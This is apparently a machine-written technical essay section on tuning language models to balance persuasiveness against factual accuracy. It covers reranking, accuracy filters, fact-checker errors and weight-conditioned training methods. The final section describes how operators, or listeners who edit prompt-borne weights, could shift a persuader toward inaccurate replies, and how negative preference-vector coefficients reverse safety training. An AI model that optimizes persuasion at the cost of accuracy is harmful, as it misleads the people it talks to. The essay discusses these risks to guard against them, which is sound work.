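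Starting with persuasion can save time, because a reward model is usually faster than a fact-checker that searches the web. The accuracy filter can also save time, and still choose the same reply, if the system ranks all candidates by predicted persuasion, checks them in that order and sends the first one that reaches 80% accuracy. If half of the candidates would pass, independently of their persuasion, this takes about two checks per turn instead of 12.

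### The cost of reranking

Reranking uses extra compute at every turn, unlike training, which uses a large amount once. With 12 candidates per turn and seven turns, the model writes 84 replies and sends seven.

Reranking also moves the system's behaviour away from the starting model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that, for each prompt,

KL divergence from the starting model ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

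This limit is 1.57 for 12 candidates and 2.05 for 20. It applies to each turn, so over seven turns the limits add up to about 11 and 14. The actual divergence can be lower. For example, if the model has only three possible replies, all equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per turn, however many candidates the system samples.

Picking the best of n sampled replies can make any one reply at most n times as likely as before. If the model writes a good reply once in 1,000 attempts, picking the best of 12 will return it at most 1.2% of the time, whereas training could make it common.

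#### When no candidate passes

If each candidate has a probability p of meeting the accuracy threshold, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each candidate has a probability p = 0.1 of being acceptable, the chance that none is acceptable is 28% with 12 candidates and 12% with 20. In a conversation with seven turns and 12 candidates per turn, the chance that at least one turn has no acceptable candidate is 90%. Reducing the per-turn chance to 1% would take 44 candidates.

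These figures hold only if every prompt is equally difficult. If p is 0.2 for half of the prompts and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but all 12 candidates fail 53% of the time. Sampling more candidates does not help on the prompts where p is 0.

When no candidate meets the accuracy floor, sending the most accurate one is simple but abandons the floor when listeners most need it. If every candidate is reply A, the listener gets a reply with 60% accuracy. A better option is to remove false claims and recheck the reply. Reply A has 12 accurate claims out of 20, so removing five false ones leaves 12 out of 15, exactly 80%. The edited reply may be less persuasive, and if the argument depended on the false claims, what remains may not make sense.

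As a last resort, the system can ask the listener a question or admit that it has no reliable evidence. Such replies make few or no factual claims, so the developer can write and check them in advance. If they earn no persuasion points and the system uses them 28% of the time, a policy that otherwise sends C averages 5.7 points instead of 8.

Training can also make failures rarer by improving the candidates. If fine-tuning on accurate examples raised each candidate's chance of success, p, from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that all 12 candidates fail would fall from 28% to 7%.

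### Errors in the fact-checker

A filter can also send an inaccurate reply if the fact-checker passes it by mistake. Suppose 90% of the model's replies are A, which is inaccurate, and 10% are C, which is accurate. If the checker passes 10% of the As and 90% of the Cs, A and C make up equal shares of the candidates that pass, so choosing one at random would send A half the time.

Choosing the most persuasive reply is worse, because a single wrongly accepted A ranks above every C. Of the replies that pass the filter, 75% are A with 12 candidates and 86% with 20. Sampling more candidates makes the result less accurate because the checker has more chances to wrongly accept an A, which the persuasion ranking then selects.

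With 12 candidates, a second checker with independent errors would reduce the share of A to 15%. But in 32% of cases no candidate would pass, up from 9% with one checker. If both checkers rely on the same misleading websites, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will help less.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fact-checker with two professionals on 198 messages. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' scores correlated at 0.67 with each other. This is good agreement, but the team had chosen messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate. Candidates for the same turn are likely to be more alike and so harder to rank correctly. Small errors also matter more near a threshold. Candidate C would fail an 80% filter if the checker wrongly rejected one of its 16 accurate claims.

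Similarly, the reply that the reward model rates most persuasive often has a score that is too high by chance, so its real effect tends to be smaller than predicted. An experiment on people, like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, therefore measures the gain better than the reward model's scores do.

### Setting the weight without retraining

A developer who uses a weighted score still has to choose the weight. In July 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposed calculating it from a limit on average cost. The method, called LARA, ranks candidates by

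reward − λ × cost,

where reward and cost measure helpfulness and harm, as in Safe RLHF. For persuasion, a floor on average accuracy would replace the limit on cost.

To find λ, the researchers sampled 20 replies from the unchanged model for each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all. For each trial value of λ, they weighted every reply in proportion to e^((reward − λ × cost)/β) and used the weighted costs to estimate the average cost. A binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step, then finds the λ at which the estimate matches the limit. This solves the same problem as Huang and colleagues' calculation of the multiplier before training, but no training follows.

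With Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20 reranking, different limits gave these results:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | – |

The reranked model met every limit for which a λ existed. The required λ rose steeply as the limit approached the lowest cost the model's replies allowed, and at a limit of −5.00 no λ was large enough. Reranking can only choose among replies the model writes, so meeting a stricter limit would require training the model or using a different one.

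#### How the calculation differs from best-of-n

The calculation describes a policy that chooses replies at random according to their weights, while best-of-n always sends the highest-ranked one. The two are nearly the same if β is small enough for the top reply to get almost all the weight, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

In the earlier example with three equally likely replies, β = 1 and an accuracy floor of 80%, the calculated k was 17.96 and the intended policy averaged 8.44 points of persuasion. But at this k, B has the highest weighted score, so best-of-12 sends B 99% of the time and averages 6.0 points and 94.7% accuracy. It meets the floor but gives up about 2.4 points more persuasion than necessary.

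Soft best-of-n sampling reduces this difference by choosing one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the intended policy and the resulting one is at most ln(1 + v/n), where v is the variance of e^(score/β) divided by its squared mean. In the example, this bound is 0.004 for 20 candidates, so the averages are almost exactly as intended.

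The results with Llama-3.2-3B were much closer to the limits than this example suggests. One reason may be that the best reply switches at a different λ for each real prompt, so the average over many prompts changes gradually. The researchers recommend sampling at least as many candidates as in the calibration, because choosing from fewer moves the output less far from the starting model than the calculation assumed.

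#### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

LARA was tested on 1,024 prompts, and separate reward and cost models scored the answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 with the calculated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which also trains the model, did best overall.

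When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, changing λ made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. A judge that mostly rates overall quality would miss a trade-off between the two. The answers may also have changed too little to affect ratings on the judge's ten-point scale, since raising λ from 0 to 0.61 lowered average cost only from −3.50 to −4.13.

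Changing the limit in LARA takes little computation, because the developer can reuse the scored replies and only has to recalculate λ. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data to choose a cautious value took about two minutes.

Using it for persuasion would require more care, because the system's early replies in a conversation affect what the listener says later. The developer would need to calibrate the weight using conversations produced with the reranker, and recalibrate if the new weight changed those conversations much.

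LARA also limits only the average and still uses a weighted score, so it does not select C when A and B are available. Adding an 80% filter would exclude A, but at k = 17.96 the system would then send B. To get C, the developer would have to lower k below 13.3 or rank the remaining candidates by persuasion alone.

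## One model that takes the weight as an input

LARA lets a developer change the balance between two scores without retraining, but the system must write and score many candidates at every turn. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this extra work by learning during training how to behave at each weight.

### The training loop

Let w be the weight on persuasion and 1 − w the weight on accuracy, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as before. For replies A, B and C, this is the same as k = 17.14 × (1 − w)/w. One training step then has five parts:

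1. Draw a weight w at random and pick a prompt.
2. Give the model both.
3. Sample a group of replies at that weight.
4. Score each reply with w × persuasion + (1 − w) × accuracy.
5. Update the model so that the better replies become more probable at that weight.

All replies in a group need the same weight, because methods such as GRPO compare them with one another. The next step draws a new weight but updates the same model. Over many steps, training maximises the reward averaged over the weights drawn. A flexible enough model would learn the best policy for each weight.

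The simplest way to supply the weight is to write it into the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) starts each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and then describes the objectives.

The weight can also change the network's parameters directly. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, use adapters, small sets of trainable numbers added to a frozen model. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per objective, and each adapted layer uses the parameters

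W(w) = W₀ + c × [w × D₁ + (1 − w) × D₂],

where W₀ is the original layer, D₁ and D₂ are the changes from the two adapters, and c is a constant. Both changes start at zero, so the model at first behaves the same at every weight. Training begins at w = 0.5 and gradually widens the range. Both scores count in each update, so D₁ can also learn from the second objective.

### Early methods

Rewarded soups (Rame et al., 2023) trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in proportion to w. Two objectives need only two training runs, but no model is trained for intermediate values of w.

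The earlier one-parameter model, which gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ and 1, shows how averaging parameters can go wrong. At t = 3 it sends A 95% of the time, and at t = −3 it sends B 95% of the time. Averaging the two parameters gives t = 0, which makes all three replies equally likely and raises C's share from 5% in both models to 33%. The averaged model scores 8.67 points for persuasion and 78.3% for accuracy, while choosing at random between the two original models could reach 79.3% accuracy at the same persuasion.

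Other early methods train a single model. SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) put desired scores in the prompt and train by imitation. Directional preference alignment (2024) uses the requested weights to select which sampled replies to train on. Conditional language policies (2024) come closest to the loop above. They supply the weight through the prompt or through learned combinations of parameters, and use the same weight to set the reward.

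### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 found

Stating a weight in the prompt has little effect without training. *MATO* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness and humour and found that prompting alone gave poorly spread trade-offs, while trained methods gave smooth ones. Lee and colleagues found that their trained model covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did given the same prompts, even on a pair of objectives it had not been trained on.

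Karouzos and Aletras tested which parts of the loop matter. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B for helpfulness and harmlessness, then evaluated each at the same eleven adapter mixtures. The range is the highest average score minus the lowest.

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weight | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
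| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weight only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The model responds to the setting only when training links the mixture to the reward weight. If only the mixture varies, the model learns the same balance for every mixture, and if only the reward weight varies, it learns one behaviour for all weights because the weight isn't part of its input.

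A prompt-conditioned model trained on the same number of replies had ranges of 0.30 and 0.38. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than the other conditioned methods and the merged models on all four base models tested, but a method that routes between separately trained adapters beat it on Olmo 3 7B.

These are averages, and a single reply may not follow the weight. For a prompt about manipulation in marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 at a helpfulness weight of 0 to 5.8 at 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at 1.

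LambdaMix also normalises each score within its group before adding the scores together. As with GDPO, the same setting can therefore produce different trade-offs for different listeners. Karouzos and Aletras found that normalisation improved hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models, but lowered it on two of the four in a mathematics task and on both models in a rewriting task.

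A conditioned model mainly saves training compute. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 GPU hours to train eleven fixed-weight models, or about 9.3 per model. They trained one conditioned model in 8.95 GPU hours, about the same as a single fixed-weight model, and its trade-offs were as good as or better than those of the eleven.

#### Which weights to train on

Whether training succeeds can depend on how the weights in step 1 are drawn. Lee and colleagues found that mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness the range of trade-offs collapsed. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored the range.

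The MAESTRO method adjusts the distribution of weights during training. Before each policy update, it samples eight weights, scores the model's replies and shifts the distribution towards weights where the weighted reward is low. It matched or beat three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives.

However, the reward can be low at some weights even when the model has nothing left to learn there. With A, B and C, a perfect policy earns 1 at w = 0 or w = 1 but only 0.5 at w = 0.5, so the method would keep moving towards balanced weights. Comparing the reward with the best achievable one would avoid this, but the developer doesn't know that maximum in advance.

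A conditioned model can also learn to ignore the weight and give much the same reply at every setting. To prevent this, Ambadkar and colleagues add the penalty

[KL(policy at w ‖ policy at w′) − α × distance between w and w′]²,

where w′ is a weight close to w. The penalty is zero when behaviour changes in proportion to the weight. But for a weighted sum of A, B and C, behaviour should stay constant over most weights and change abruptly at one. The penalty makes the setting more responsive by moving the model away from that optimum.

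### What happens between A and B

A model trained on weighted sums has the same limits as the sums. Without a KL penalty, its ideal reply switches from A to B as k passes 17.14, and is never C at any setting.

A real network's output usually changes more gradually with its input, so near the threshold it may produce something between A and B. It could choose between the two replies at random, which would put its average scores on the frontier. It could also write a blended reply that keeps some of A's false claims and drops some of its persuasive ones. If that reply scored 7 points and 70% accuracy, C would beat it on both. The training objective doesn't guarantee that a blend lands on the frontier, but further training would discourage blending, because away from the threshold either A or B gets a higher reward.

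Combining the predictions of two trained models has the same limit. Suppose one model is optimal for persuasion alone and the other for accuracy alone, both with the same KL penalty:

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(persuasion/β) and π₂(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(accuracy/β).

Raising the first to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, then multiplying, gives

π₁(y)ʷ × π₂(y)¹⁻ʷ ∝ π₀(y) × e^([w × persuasion + (1 − w) × accuracy]/β).

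Combining the end policies this way gives exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, combining the two end policies equally gives 34.4% A, 34.4% B and 31.3% C, the same as training at w = 0.5. Multi-objective decoding, a 2024 method, applies this idea one token at a time, so it is an approximation. It needs no training for intermediate weights, but it has to run every model for each token.

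### Asking for a target instead of a weight

A request such as "accuracy of at least 80%" can select C directly, because it does not rank replies by a weighted sum. In Rewards-in-Context, the developer scores existing replies, adds each reply's scores to its prompt and trains the model to imitate the reply. When the model is used, the prompt contains the desired scores.

If the training data contain A, B and C equally often, a request for at least 80% accuracy should produce B and C equally often, because both qualify. Those replies average 7 points of persuasion and 87.5% accuracy. If the request also specifies 8 points of persuasion, only C qualifies. If the data contain no replies like C, the model has to extrapolate to produce one. A request for 12 points and 95% accuracy has no matching examples either, so the developer needs to know which combinations are possible.

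Noisy labels weaken the method further. Suppose each persuasion label is one listener's change in opinion, equally likely to be 6 points above or below the reply's true score. A's labels are 18 or 6, B's are 12 or 0, and C's are 14 or 2. Each reply reaches 12 points half the time, so a model prompted for at least 12 points learns to send all three equally often. As with Chebyshev scoring, using a reward model's predictions would avoid this problem but add that model's errors. When Lee and colleagues rescored replies with reward models not used in training, the results for Rewards-in-Context dropped sharply, while MAESTRO kept its lead.

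Reinforcement learning can also use a target. A developer could draw an accuracy floor c for each prompt, give it to the model and reward

persuasion − 50 × max(0, c − accuracy)

for each reply. This is the hinge penalty with the threshold as an input. The best reply is A at c = 60%, C at c = 80% and B at c = 95%, so one model could learn all three if it samples them often enough.

Like an accuracy floor, a target is easier to understand than a weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) asks what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean to a user.

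### Preference vectors

Parameters can also be combined after training without averaging whole models. In April 2025, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four models from the same starting point using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons between replies without a reward model. One model learned to prefer the more helpful of two replies, and another the less helpful. The other two learned to prefer the more harmless and the less harmless reply, respectively.

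Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and the same subtraction gives a harmlessness vector. The final model is

starting model + η₁ × helpfulness vector + η₂ × harmlessness vector.

The user can change η₁ and η₂ in seconds. Unlike w and 1 − w, they don't have to add up to 1. Adding an objective requires only a vector for that objective. The table gives the helpfulness score first and the harmlessness score second, with both coefficients set to 1. The scores come from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, and higher is better for both.

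| Model | Preference vectors | Safe RLHF | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 / 3.59 | 0.94 / 5.04 | 0.46 / 4.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.00 / 3.25 | 1.58 / 5.44 | 1.81 / 5.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 / 2.47 | −3.69 / 1.69 | −1.81 / 2.90 |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model in every row, but on the two Llama models they were less harmless than both alternatives. They beat Safe RLHF on both scores only on Mistral. Liang and colleagues also report that changing the coefficients shifts helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly. That does not mean the intermediate models are on the frontier, since the one-parameter model above also changes smoothly. In later tests by Karouzos and Aletras, LambdaMix, which trains its mixtures jointly, had higher hypervolume than preference vectors on all four base models.

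Applying this method to persuasion would require training a model to prefer inaccurate replies. The developer would have to keep that model secure, even though it would be used only for subtraction.

### Why even weights give uneven trade-offs

A user who moves a setting from 0.25 to 0.5 might expect about the same change as from 0 to 0.25. With A, B and C equally likely at the start and β = 0.1 on the rescaled scores, the ideal policies are far from even:

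| w | Average persuasion | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 94.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 78.1% |
| 0.75 | 11.9 | 60.8% |
| 1 | 12.0 | 60.0% |

The first and last quarters of the range change accuracy by about 1 percentage point each, while the two middle quarters change it by 15 and 17. The reason is that

rate of change of average (persuasion − accuracy) = variance of (persuasion − accuracy) / β.

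At w = 0 the policy almost always sends B, so the variance is small and a small change in weight has little effect. At w = 0.5 it sends A on some occasions and B on others, each often, and the same change has nearly a hundred times the effect.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive a formula of this kind and use it to choose better weights. When the formula isn't available, their method estimates the spacing from trained policies:

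1. Train policies at evenly spaced weights.
2. Measure the distances between neighbouring policies' scores and add them up along the frontier.
3. Choose new weights that divide the total distance into equal parts.
4. Continue training at the new weights and repeat.

In the example, the first correction moves the three middle weights from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to about 0.37, 0.52 and 0.64. Further rounds bring them close to 0.44, 0.51 and 0.58, where each step changes accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. SURF normally applies only part of each correction, because partly trained policies give unreliable distances.

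Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on summaries of Reddit posts, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and separate reward models for summary quality and factual faithfulness. With SURF, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring policies was 30% of the average gap, compared with 65% for evenly spaced weights. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03 with the same amount of training. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9 on average, but it varied so much between test batches that this figure is unreliable.

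SURF trained a separate policy for each weight, but the same correction could convert a user's setting into the weight given to a conditioned model. A user who asks for the midpoint would get w = 0.51, and one who asks for a quarter of the way from accuracy to persuasion would get w = 0.44. The correction spaces out the trade-offs that a scoring rule can reach but does not add new ones. SURF also works with Chebyshev scoring, and Jiang and colleagues report that this combination spaced trade-offs more evenly on two non-convex test problems.

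### Non-convex frontiers in GraphAllocBench

Conditioned policies perform poorly on some non-convex frontiers even when the training rule can select points on them. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated city where an agent divides limited resources among products. The agent receives the weights as an input and is trained using PPO with smooth Chebyshev scoring. The table compares this method with Pareto set learning, another conditioned method. A value of 1 means the policy reaches the full hypervolume of the true frontier, and each value is an average over five runs.

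| Frontier | PPO | Pareto set learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Several separate segments | 0.599 | 0.912 |
| Non-convex and discontinuous, 2 objectives | 0.282 | 0.211 |
| Non-convex and discontinuous, 5 objectives | 0.295 | 0.197 |

The other two methods did worse than PPO on the last two problems. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.213 for PPO on the third problem.

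The published formulas for the third problem show why it is hard. Making none of the first product is always best, so only the quantity of the second matters:

| Units of second product | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.05 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 17.6 to 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 3.03 |

Making one to five units lowers the first objective without improving the second. An agent that learns in small steps therefore has to get through five worse outcomes before it gets any benefit. Jiang and colleagues observed many policies stuck in this region.

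Hypervolume usually depends little on the middle of a frontier, but here six units account for about half of the hypervolume. The low scores therefore show that policies often miss the dent in the frontier, but non-convexity may not be the only cause, because the reward for the second objective is also absent over much of the range. A persuasion task would be comparable if removing the first few false claims weakened an argument and only a complete rewrite made it accurate.

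As with replies A and B, a random mixture makes the points in the dent unnecessary. Making zero units half the time and seven units the other half averages 9.7 and 1.5 on the two objectives, which is better on both than always making six.

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether raising an objective's weight raises its score. PPO got 0.955 out of 1 on this measure for this problem. Changing the weight can therefore move results in the right direction while most of them remain far from the frontier, so a developer needs to check both the direction and the distance from the frontier.

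### Who controls the setting

No published study appears to train a persuader with an adjustable accuracy weight. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for persuasion alone, as did Cheng and You. The closest experiments are on summaries, but Lee and colleagues found that their reward models for quality and faithfulness were almost independent, which left little to trade off. Persuasion and accuracy would probably conflict more.

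Letting the operator choose the setting would also create a conflict of interest, because the operator benefits from persuasion while the listener is harmed by false claims and may not know the setting exists. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users of their method can lower the weight on harmlessness, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed.

Restricting the range of weights works poorly for A, B and C. Without a KL penalty, a maximum w above 0.5 still allows A, and a maximum below 0.5 leaves only B. A fixed accuracy floor at every setting is more useful. If every reply must be at least 80% accurate, A is never allowed, and the output switches between C and B at k = 2/0.15 = 13.3. The most persuasive setting then gives C, which no weight could produce without the floor. As with any floor on every reply, the developer still has to check replies before sending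 them.

A floor on average accuracy has to hold at each setting separately. If 3/7 of the settings drawn in training lead to A and 4/7 lead to B, accuracy averages 80% overall, but an operator who always chooses the most persuasive setting would send every listener a reply with 60% accuracy.

Security also depends on where the weight enters the model. If it is part of the prompt, anyone who can add text to the prompt, including the listener, may be able to change it. The model may also respond to settings that nobody tested, as the transfer to a new pair of objectives suggests. An adapter mixture is harder for outsiders to change, because only the person running the model sets it. That person can also give a preference vector a negative coefficient, which moves the model towards the behaviour the vector was meant to remove. The accuracy check should therefore run outside the model and work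 the same way at every setting. An operator with a copy of the model's parameters can still skip the check.
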